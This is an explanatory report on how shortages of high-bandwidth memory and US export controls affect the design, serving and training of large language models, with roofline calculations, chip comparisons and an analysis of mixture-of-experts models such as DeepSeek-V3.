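# How shortages of high-bandwidth memory affect the design and training of AI models

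## Why does memory speed limit a language model?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside a processor, so data moves between them much faster than with ordinary memory. Every major maker of AI chips uses it, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). For each word or so that a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents) writes, the processor must fetch billions of numbers from HBM, which often takes longer than calculating with them. Developers who cannot get enough HBM therefore have a reason to design their models differently. The strength of that reason depends on which data the processor has to fetch and how often.

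### Weights, tokens and the KV cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, based on the tokens so far. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define this computation. They are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token.

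The weights are arranged in layers, and the tokens pass through one layer after another. One part of each layer transforms each token separately, and the other part, attention, lets a token draw on earlier ones. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the newest token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score, turns the scores into proportions, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. This lets a pronoun on page ten use information about a name on page one.

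The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so serving software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the cache grows with every token, and ordinary attention has to read all of it to produce the next token.

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input at once. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Both stages use the same weights, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes prefill as multiplying matrices by matrices and decode as multiplying matrices by single vectors, which involves far less arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory.

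Decode usually takes most of the time. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) timed a small model, OPT-2.7B, on requests with 161 input tokens and 338 output tokens, and prefill always took less than 5% of the total time. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) estimated that chips use their arithmetic units about three times as efficiently on input as on output, and noted that OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o reflected this difference, with output tokens costing roughly three times as much as input tokens.

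### Bandwidth, capacity and the links between chips

In an HBM stack, tiny vertical wires run through the layers of memory, and the stack shares a silicon base with the processor. This allows many more parallel channels than a circuit board does. According to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), a 48-gigabyte stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, delivers roughly 1,638 gigabytes per second, while a 64-gigabyte module of ordinary server memory delivers about 51. Memory on the processor itself is faster still, but very little of it fits. Cerebras and Groq built chips that used only on-chip memory, and Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external memory because language models had become too large for on-chip memory alone.

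"Short of memory" can mean several things, and NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, shows how they differ. Its memory capacity, the amount it can hold, is 80 gigabytes. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read what is there, is 3.35 terabytes per second. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with neighbouring chips, is 900 gigabytes per second on NVIDIA's data sheet. That last figure adds both directions together, so a chip receives at most 450, and Erdil puts the link to chips in other servers at about 50. A byte in a neighbour's memory is therefore some seven times slower to fetch than a byte in the chip's own, and a byte in another server nearly seventy times slower. Buying a second chip doubles capacity and total memory bandwidth, but it also brings these slower links into the work. (A developer may simply have too few chips,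 which is a different problem again.)

Engineers have worried about the gap between processor and memory speeds since at least 1994, when William Wulf and Sally McKee named it the "memory wall". Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. That comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic, which matters much more for scientific simulation than for language models. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, said in a 2026 lecture hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company, that the ratio relevant to language models had stayed "reasonably stable" over the last three NVIDIA generations. The gap is real, but it may not be growing much for language models.

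### The roofline rule

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave engineers the standard way to tell which limit applies. It starts from a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. Then:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, this forms a line that slopes upward and then goes flat. Programs under the slope are memory-bound, and those under the flat part are compute-bound. The corner where the two parts meet marks the lowest intensity at which a chip can reach full speed. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) explains that faster arithmetic does not speed up a memory-bound operation, and that reducing memory traffic does not speed up a compute-bound one.

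Erdil takes the H100's peak as about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing that by the chip's memory bandwidth, 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, shows that it must perform about 600 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so if a weight occupies one byte, decoding for a single user performs 2 operations per byte. The arithmetic units therefore stand idle more than 99% of the time. NVIDIA lists a peak nearly twice as high as Erdil's figure, which would widen the gap.

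During prefill, by contrast, a chip processing a 1,000-token prompt uses each weight it fetches 1,000 times. That makes 2,000 operations per byte, far beyond the corner, so prefill is usually compute-bound. By the same calculation, however, a prompt of under about 300 tokens is memory-bound if processed alone.

Operators can raise the intensity of decode by batching, which means serving many users together. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch. Pope said that a new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, and that running without batches can make each token a thousand times more expensive. On the H100 figures above, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 300 users.

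That balance leaves out the KV cache. Users share the weights, but each has a separate conversation, so a batch of 300 has 300 caches to read. Adding users increases arithmetic and cache reads in equal proportion, so attention still performs the same number of operations per byte read. Erdil calculates that this number can be at most 2g/p, where g is the number of queries that share each key and value, and p is the number of bytes per stored value. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so g is 8. With two-byte values, its attention can reach at most 8 operations per byte, while an H100 needs about 300 to run at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

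Measurements agree with this. Recasens and colleagues traced the activity inside an H100 and found that output stops rising at large batches because of memory, not because the chip runs out of arithmetic, as many engineers had assumed. During attention, the processor spent over half its cycles stalled, waiting for data. Going from one user to 256 raised OPT-2.7B's output from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, a 34-fold gain where perfect sharing would have given 256-fold. The models they tested are small and old, and give every query head its own keys and values, which is the worst case for memory traffic. Newer models do several times better, but are still well short of the corner by Erdil's ceiling.

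### A model with 70 billion parameters on one chip

Putting the pieces together gives a lower limit on the time for one decode step:

time per step ≥ the larger of (pN + bK) / B and 2Nb / C

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, b the number of users, K the size of one user's KV cache in bytes, B the memory bandwidth and C the peak arithmetic speed. The formula omits the small amount of arithmetic inside attention. Erdil uses this form for short contexts, and Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) use the same memory term in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of what ideal hardware could do.

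An H100 running a dense model with 70 billion weights at one byte each has to read 70 gigabytes per token, assuming one user and a context short enough to ignore. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes 21 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic needs only about 0.07 milliseconds, so a processor with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would produce text no faster. Actual speeds are lower because sustained bandwidth is below the data sheet's peak. Erdil assumes 75% of the peak, which gives about 36 tokens per second.

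Now give the user a long document. Suppose the model has the shape of Llama 3 70B: 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each, and 128 numbers per head, a figure that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists along with a maximum context of 128K tokens. Each token then adds

2 (a key and a value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

to the cache. A full context of 131,072 tokens comes to 43 gigabytes. Together with the weights that makes 113 gigabytes, and the chip holds 80. So the model does not run slowly on this chip; it does not run at all. After the weights there is room for about 30,000 tokens of context, less whatever the software needs as working space.

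Even if one H100 had enough capacity, its bandwidth would limit it to one token every 34 milliseconds, or about 30 tokens per second, down from 48. Two H100s have enough capacity, and each reads half the data at the same time, so a token takes at least 17 milliseconds, plus the time the chips spend exchanging results. A single chip from NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin generation, which by Pope's figures has 288 gigabytes of memory and about 20 terabytes per second of bandwidth, could read all the data in under 6 milliseconds.

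Capacity also affects speed by limiting the batch size. The 10 gigabytes left on the H100 hold the caches of about 30 users with 1,000 tokens each, but balancing memory and arithmetic would take 300 users. Memory therefore fills up long before the chip reaches its arithmetic limit, and too few users share each read of the weights. Davies and colleagues calculated the same effect for a system of eight chips serving Llama 3 70B. The full system could produce 48,000 tokens per second in total with 4,000 tokens of context per user, but only 1,500 with 128,000 tokens of context, because so few users fit.

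Erdil nonetheless argues that capacity rarely constrains an efficient service on NVIDIA hardware. Reading all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so a service that gives each user more than about 41 tokens per second can't read the whole memory at each step, and extra capacity would go unused. Davies and colleagues call capacity "the first challenge", but their full system gives each user only 43 tokens per second, close to the speed below which Erdil's argument no longer applies. Operators selling cheap, slow output in bulk will want more capacity, while those selling speed will want more bandwidth. In both cases the model has to fit in memory, so capacity sets the smallest number of chips that can run it.

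### When the links set the pace

Large services split each layer of a model across many chips, which makes memory bandwidth less of a limit. Each chip reads only a small share of the weights, so reading takes proportionally less time. But the chips then have to combine partial results several times per layer, and each exchange takes some minimum time however little data it carries.

Erdil counts four exchanges per layer, each taking at least 6.8 microseconds, which adds up to 2.2 milliseconds per token for a model with 80 layers. Reading the 70 gigabytes takes only 0.9 milliseconds when they are spread over 24 H100s. Erdil concludes that, at short contexts, network delay limits output speed most, and doubling memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by 20% at most. Groq's chips offer some support for this conclusion. They had up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth each, 24 times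 the H100's, but served models only two to three times faster than the best NVIDIA-based provider.

Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA view bandwidth more favourably, largely because they assume faster exchanges, taking between 0.2 and 1.5 microseconds. Even so, in their model, going from 8 chips to 128 makes Llama 3 70B only about four times faster for a single user. They also say that delays much above a microsecond would waste the extra bandwidth. The two analyses therefore differ more in how fast they expect the network to be than in their view of memory.

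The objection is much weaker at long contexts. Cache reads grow with the number of users and the length of their contexts, and larger batches don't reduce the reads per user. Erdil finds that, at such lengths, models with conventional attention, in which 4 to 12 queries share each key and value, are memory-bound at any batch size. Contexts have also been getting longer. Ma and Patterson point to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and add every step to the cache.

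### Four ways to read less

A developer who cannot buy more bandwidth can still change the other terms in the formula. A smaller model reduces the number of weights read per token, as does a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of a large model. The developer can also reduce the context read by storing fewer keys and values or by reading only the ones that matter. Using fewer bytes per number shrinks both the weights and the cache. At half a byte per weight, the 21 milliseconds in the example become 10.5. Not all of these options save capacity, because a model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token still has to store the other nine tenths.

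The remaining option is to get more tokens out of each memory read. Batching does this across users. For a single user, the usual method is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts or rejects each drafted token by a rule that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. Erdil calculates that if it accepts 80% of them, a dense model with 405 billion parameters runs about twice as fast at the same cost per token. Long contexts reduce the benefit of speculative decoding less than that of batching, because the drafted tokens belong to one conversation and can share a single read of its cache. Even so, memory speed may still limit attention. *PAPI* (2025) analyzes the model OPT-30B on NVIDIA's older A100 chip with 32 users. The weight layers became compute-bound once drafts exceeded six tokens,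 but attention was still memory-bound at eight.

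## Who is short of high-bandwidth memory?

In late 2026 HBM is expensive for everyone, which raises the price of AI chips, but US law also limits which chips and how much memory Chinese companies can buy. Chinese developers may not get a chip at all, or may get a version that NVIDIA has slowed down in one respect to satisfy the export rules. The feature that NVIDIA slows down has changed since 2022, so Chinese developers have not always been short of memory in particular.

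### The worldwide shortage

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States account for 97% of the silicon wafers that go into HBM, according to AI Frontiers. They also make ordinary memory (DRAM) and have been moving production between the two.

In August 2026 Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, told a chip conference that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, to hold the same amount of data. He said the ratio is getting worse with each generation, as Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reported. The extra area makes HBM much faster.

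HBM also sells for about five times as much per bit. Since a wafer of HBM holds a third as many bits, it brings in roughly 1.7 times the revenue of a wafer of DDR5, before counting the higher cost of making it. Memory makers therefore have a good reason to switch wafers to HBM, and the switch has made ordinary memory scarce. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63% in the second and 13–18% in the third, to about three and a half times their level at the end of 2025. If the price of DDR5 rose by another two thirds while the price of HBM stayed the same, a wafer of either would bring in the same revenue. Makers can therefore use the high price of ordinary memory to argue for charging more for HBM as well, and *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) reported that SK Hynix was gaining this kind of leverage over the price of HBM4.

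So far, high prices have led manufacturers to ship very little extra memory. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter at nearly $200 billion, up 369% in a year, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last through 2030. The company has an interest in customers believing this, since it kept about 80% of its revenue as operating profit that quarter. Its long-term agreements are better evidence, because they already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Investors were less convinced, and SK Hynix shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the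 year, partly because of fears that spending on AI would slow.

Micron also claimed in its presentation that arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold. At those rates, the number of operations a chip must do per byte to stay busy would rise by at least half every two years. This is hard to reconcile with Pope's remark that the ratio has held fairly steady over recent NVIDIA generations. NVIDIA's bandwidth figures fit Pope's account better, since they rose about sixfold from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, or nearly 2.5-fold every two years. This may be because NVIDIA can place more stacks around each processor, so that a chip's bandwidth grows faster than a single stack's. But more stacks require more wafers, and Tom's Hardware reports that memory already makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two processors.

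### Buyers outside China

Outside China, the loudest complaints come from companies that buy ordinary memory. HP told investors in February that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier. Ganglani lists data centre operators and makers of phones, PCs and game consoles among those under pressure, but names no AI developer.

Most AI developers get their HBM already attached to the processors they buy or rent, so a shortage reaches them as a higher price or a longer wait. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, so if HBM prices doubled, a chip would cost about 50% more to make. Higher prices give every developer a reason to use memory sparingly, as they would any expensive input, but that is different from being unable to buy HBM.

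### The H800 and the H20

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. In *Ban the H20*, an essay arguing for tighter controls, Somala explains that the thresholds covered arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth. NVIDIA responded with the H800, essentially an H100 with the same memory but slower links to other chips. BIS extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had stocked up on it.

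For its next chip for China, the H20, NVIDIA instead cut arithmetic speed far below the H100's but provided more memory, with 96 gigabytes against 80, and more bandwidth, with 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. On the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the extra bandwidth makes decode for a single user about 19% faster than on the H100, and Somala gives a figure of 20%. The H20 also has room for about 79,000 tokens of context after the weights are loaded, more than twice as many as the H100. It is slower than the H100 when arithmetic is the limit, as in prefill and most training.

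The table compares these chips with others discussed below. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for each chip, using the 70-billion-parameter model with one user and a short context.

| Chip | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic and interconnect | Limit for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | About 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second; 900 GB/s between chips | 48 |
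| NVIDIA H800 | Same as H100 | Same as H100 | Slower interconnect than the H100 | 48 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Far less arithmetic than the H100 | 57 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | About 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 69 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 6 TB/s | 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 86 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | About 20 TB/s | Newest NVIDIA generation | About 290 |
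| Huawei Ascend 910C | Eight HBM stacks | Similar to H100 | About 60% of the H100's overall inference speed | About 48 |

The H200 and MI325X figures come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's summary of the export rules, and the Rubin figures come from Pope. The 910C memory comparison comes from AI Frontiers. Somala credits the 60% figure to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, which reached it after tuning its software for the chip. If the 910C can read memory about as fast as an H100 but still runs models at 60% of the H100's speed, memory bandwidth can't be the only limit on its performance.

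These differences matter for any claim that scarcity shaped a model. A developer training on H800s in 2023 had as much memory bandwidth per chip as an American rival with H100s, but had to worry about traffic between chips. A developer serving users on H20s in 2024 had more memory bandwidth per chip than that rival, but less computing power. If the second developer then designed a model that reads less memory, slow memory in its chips would be a weak explanation. The developer might have had too few chips, or wanted to serve more users on each one. Many companies also owned a mixture of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that NVIDIA made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China, where companies already had H800s and older A100s.

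### The ban on HBM itself

The rules on finished chips still let Chinese chipmakers buy HBM and mount it beside their own processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted that route in December 2024. It requires a licence for HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. An exception lets suppliers from the United States and certain allied countries ship HBM below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre without a licence. They must send it directly to the plant that joins it to a processor, and the finished chip must generally stay under the performance limits.

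The rule took effect on 2 December, but suppliers had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies used those weeks to buy 7 million HBM chips from Samsung, probably worth over $1 billion. Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million stacks in the nine months when US officials were signalling that controls were coming. AI Frontiers says the two sets of purchases could supply about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

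That number assumes that every assembled chip works. If 70% did, the stockpile would be enough for about 1.1 million working chips. Both numbers are much larger than the 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 older 910Bs that, according to Somala, Huawei planned to make in 2025, so memory probably did not limit Huawei's output that year.

China also seems to have stockpiled much of the HBM it bought from Samsung. According to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, yet sales to China made up 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. Samsung was one of the two companies that dominated the market, so those sales should have been well over 1% of the world total.

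More HBM reached China through a loophole, because the rule did not cover HBM already built into a chip. In late 2024 and early 2025, Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis believes this trade has since stopped.

Once stockpiles run out, the main candidate to replace them is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. In December 2024 Wang judged that CXMT, which had only recently begun mass production of HBM2, was six to eight years behind the leaders. By February 2026 it was developing HBM3, which AI Frontiers put at three to four years behind. The second gap is smaller partly because it is based on a product that CXMT was not yet making in volume.

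AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese manufacturers could produce about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for some 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, and calls the estimate "highly uncertain". It may be even looser than that suggests. A die is normally a single layer of silicon, and an HBM stack contains several. The calculation gives each AI chip eight stacks and assumes that 70% of finished chips work:

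7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000

The estimate comes to 600,000 chips only if "dies" means complete stacks. If the 7 million are single layers and each stack has eight, China could make fewer than 80,000 chips. The estimate also assumes that most of the output will be HBM3, although the leading Chinese firm was still making HBM2 when the year began. CXMT has probably bought enough foreign equipment to keep going through 2026 or 2027, but it would struggle to expand after that.

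### The H200 and the number of chips

Meanwhile, US policy on selling finished chips to China tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). By late July the government was signalling that it might allow the sales (Fortune, 2025). On 8 December President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a much better chip, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra.

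The H200 does about as much arithmetic as the H100 but has 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more capacity. The 70-billion-parameter model with its full context, which was too big for one H100, fits on one H200 with 28 gigabytes to spare. A developer with enough H200s would have little trouble with memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips below set limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit is 6.5 terabytes per second, about a third of Rubin's bandwidth. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and may ship at most half as many units to China as to customers in the United States.

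Few of the Nvidia H200 chips reached Chinese data centres. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company had a US licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

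By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to Reuters figures repeated in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips were held there because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on US technology, had not approved large-scale imports. If the 600,000 figure is right, the stored chips roughly equal all those that China's own HBM could support in 2026 on the optimistic reading above. The figure may be too high, because NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far below the price of an H200. On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason.

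Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which BIS restricted two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Memory does not count towards it, and HBM sold on its own is covered by the separate 2024 control, not this rule.

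In December 2026, a Chinese developer that wants H200s is short of chips. Each H200 has plenty of memory, but the US government limits how many the developer can use abroad, and the Chinese government limits how many it can import. For a developer that relies on Huawei, however, the supply of HBM may determine how many Ascend chips Huawei can build once the stockpile is gone.

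## Does a mixture of experts save memory bandwidth?

A mixture of experts is the best-known way to run a very large model on limited hardware. It splits most of the model into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. This saves a great deal of memory bandwidth for a single user, but the saving shrinks as more users share a batch, and little of it is left in a service the size of DeepSeek's. The design still saves a lot of arithmetic at that scale, which helps a developer short of chips more than one short of memory.

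### How a token reaches its experts

In a dense model, the part of each layer that transforms tokens separately is one wide network. A mixture has many narrower ones, the experts, and a router that chooses among them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers, 58 of which contain 256 routed experts each. The router scores every routed expert between 0 and 1 for the token at hand and picks the eight with the highest scores. The token also passes through one shared expert, whatever the router chooses. The layer then adds everything up:

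output = token + shared expert's result + Σ gᵢ × (result of chosen expert i)

Here gᵢ is expert i's score divided by the sum of the eight chosen scores.

The router is trained along with the rest of the model and learns which experts to send each token to. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, but some specialization emerges. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that tokens from mathematics and programming tests were less evenly spread over the experts than tokens from general-knowledge tests, and that later layers were more specialized than early ones.

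A router may send most tokens to a few experts unless something balances the load. The other experts then learn little, and all the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold the busy experts. The usual remedy is a penalty for uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights gᵢ still come from the original scores.

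Each of V3's routed experts consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million weights. There are 256 of these experts in each of 58 layers, and together they hold 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A token uses eight of them per layer, about 20 billion weights in all, plus about 17 billion in attention, the shared experts and the rest of the model. These add up to the 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reports.

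The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion. Over the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's training, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, while the Llama model would take 3.6 × 10²⁵. This tenfold saving would be just as large on chips with unlimited memory bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues say V3 performs as well as the dense models or better, but the models also differ in their training data and methods, so that result can't be attributed to routing alone.

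### Larger batches use up the saving

For one user, V3 reads 37 billion weights per token, and the dense Llama model reads 405 billion. With more users in the batch, each token picks its own eight experts, and the chips must read every expert that at least one token has picked. If the router chose at random, the chance that a given token misses a given expert would be 1 − 8/256. For B tokens, the expected number of routed experts read in each layer is then

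256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)ᴮ)

The table turns this into gigabytes, with one byte per weight and one new token per user.

| Users in the batch | Routed experts read per layer | V3 weights read per step | V3, per token | Dense 405B model, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 37 GB | 37 GB | 405 GB |
| 8 | 57 | 163 GB | 20 GB | 51 GB |
| 32 | 163 | 434 GB | 13.6 GB | 12.7 GB |
| 128 | 252 | 659 GB | 5.2 GB | 3.2 GB |

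With about 29 or more users, the mixture reads more weights per step than the dense model with 405 billion parameters. At 128 users it reads nearly all its weights, about 18 times as much as a dense model with 37 billion parameters would read. These are upper estimates, because real routers distribute tokens unevenly, and a popular expert serves many tokens with one read. *Pangu Pro MoE* shows an extreme case in the older DeepSeek-V2, where one expert handled up to 30% of all tokens.

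Each routed expert in V3 receives on average only a 32nd of the batch, so the GPU does little computation with each expert's weights after reading them. The balance point on an H100 therefore rises 32-fold, from about 300 users to about 9,600.

Elango, Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) made a similar calculation in *LatentMoE* for Qwen3-235B, which picks 8 of 128 experts, running in 4-bit arithmetic on the newer GB200. They found that an expert needs at least 1,418 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, while services that must answer quickly typically have a few hundred per expert. But their formula counts one byte per number, and a 4-bit number takes half a byte. Correcting this lowers the threshold to about 430 tokens, so such services may be much closer to it than the paper suggests.

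The single-user saving is most useful outside data centres. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V2, with 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, writes nearly 20 tokens per second on a PC with an AI processor, where dense models of similar ability stay below 10. All of V3 ran at about the same speed on a server with one consumer graphics card, costing around $10,000. At half a byte per weight, V3 reads 18.5 gigabytes per token, so 20 tokens per second takes 370 gigabytes per second. Eight ordinary server memory modules can supply that. One person running a mixture therefore needs a lot of memory, but most of it need not be HBM. (The price dates from 2025, before ordinary memory became several times more expensive.)

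In a data centre, the same weights are hard to fit in memory. At one byte each, V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on a single H100.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

DeepSeek deals with both the capacity and the reading time through expert parallelism, which gives each chip only a few experts. The V3 report describes a decoding unit of 320 H800s. In each layer, 256 of them hold one routed expert each, and the other 64 hold the shared expert and spare copies of busy experts. DeepSeek periodically changes which experts it copies as the load changes.

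Each chip then reads only 44 megabytes of expert weights per layer, which takes an H800 about 13 microseconds. An expert usually processes no more than 256 tokens at a time, just under the 300 at which the arithmetic would take longer than reading the weights. So the experts are still memory-bound, as stated in the report, but they have so few weights to read that faster memory would save little time. The unit has 25,600 gigabytes of memory in total, 38 times the size of the model, which leaves a lot of room for KV caches.

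The cost is traffic between chips. In every layer, each token's list of numbers has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Zhao and colleagues worked out how fast decode could be if this traffic were the only limit. They assumed 32 tokens per chip, nine destinations per token (eight routed experts and the shared one), about 7,000 numbers per token, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. With 400-gigabit network links, which carry 50 gigabytes per second, one round trip takes

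3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

The system works on two half-batches in turn, so that one computes while the other communicates. A layer therefore takes two such periods, or 242 microseconds, and 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds. No user can get more than 67 tokens per second, however fast the memory. (Only 58 layers have routed experts, so the strict figure is nearer 14 milliseconds.)

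NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 GB200 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same calculation gives 0.82 milliseconds per token there, or about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues call this figure purely theoretical. It does look out of reach, because the calculation ignores the fixed delay in starting each exchange. If Erdil's estimate of at least 6.8 microseconds applied here, the delays alone would add up to about 1.7 milliseconds, twice the calculated time per token. Long contexts would slow both systems further, because attention would then take most of the time. Even so, on ordinary network links V3 spends about nine times as long moving tokens between chips as reading expert weights, so a developer in DeepSeek's position would gain more from better links than from better HBM.

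### Restricting where a token can go

Training V3 involved the same traffic, again on H800s with their slowed links. The links inside a server carry 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, less than half the H100's rate, and Zhao and colleagues could use about 160. Each chip's network link to other servers carries 50, of which about 40 is usable. DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts over eight servers, 32 on each. It sent a token to each server no more than once over the slower network, and the chips inside then passed it to one another over the faster links.

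With this method, the traffic between servers depends on how many servers a token visits. DeepSeek capped the number at four. For each server, the router adds the token's two highest expert scores, and it keeps the four servers with the highest totals. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts on those four servers.

In the worst case, this limit halves the traffic, from eight servers to four. The average saving is only about a quarter, because eight experts chosen at random would sit on about 5.3 different servers. The drawback is that a token sometimes can't use one of its eight best experts. This is probably the clearest case in V3 of a hardware restriction changing the model itself, and the restriction was on interconnect bandwidth.

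DeepSeek removed the limit in its next generation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model, V4-Pro, sends each token to 6 of 384 routed experts per layer, which can be on any number of servers. To keep training efficient, DeepSeek redesigned how it divides the work, partly by using a program that splits the experts into small groups. While the chips compute one group, they fetch the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. For ordinary serving, DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times over strong existing methods on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips.

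The report also gives a rule for when computing can completely hide the traffic. Each expert a token visits requires 6hd operations and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the length of the token's list and d is the expert's inner width. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro. A chip doing 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure used earlier for the H100, would therefore need links of about 325 gigabytes per second. The links inside an H100 server are that fast. Those inside an H800 server are slower, but they are fast enough when the chips compute well below their peak speed, as they usually do.

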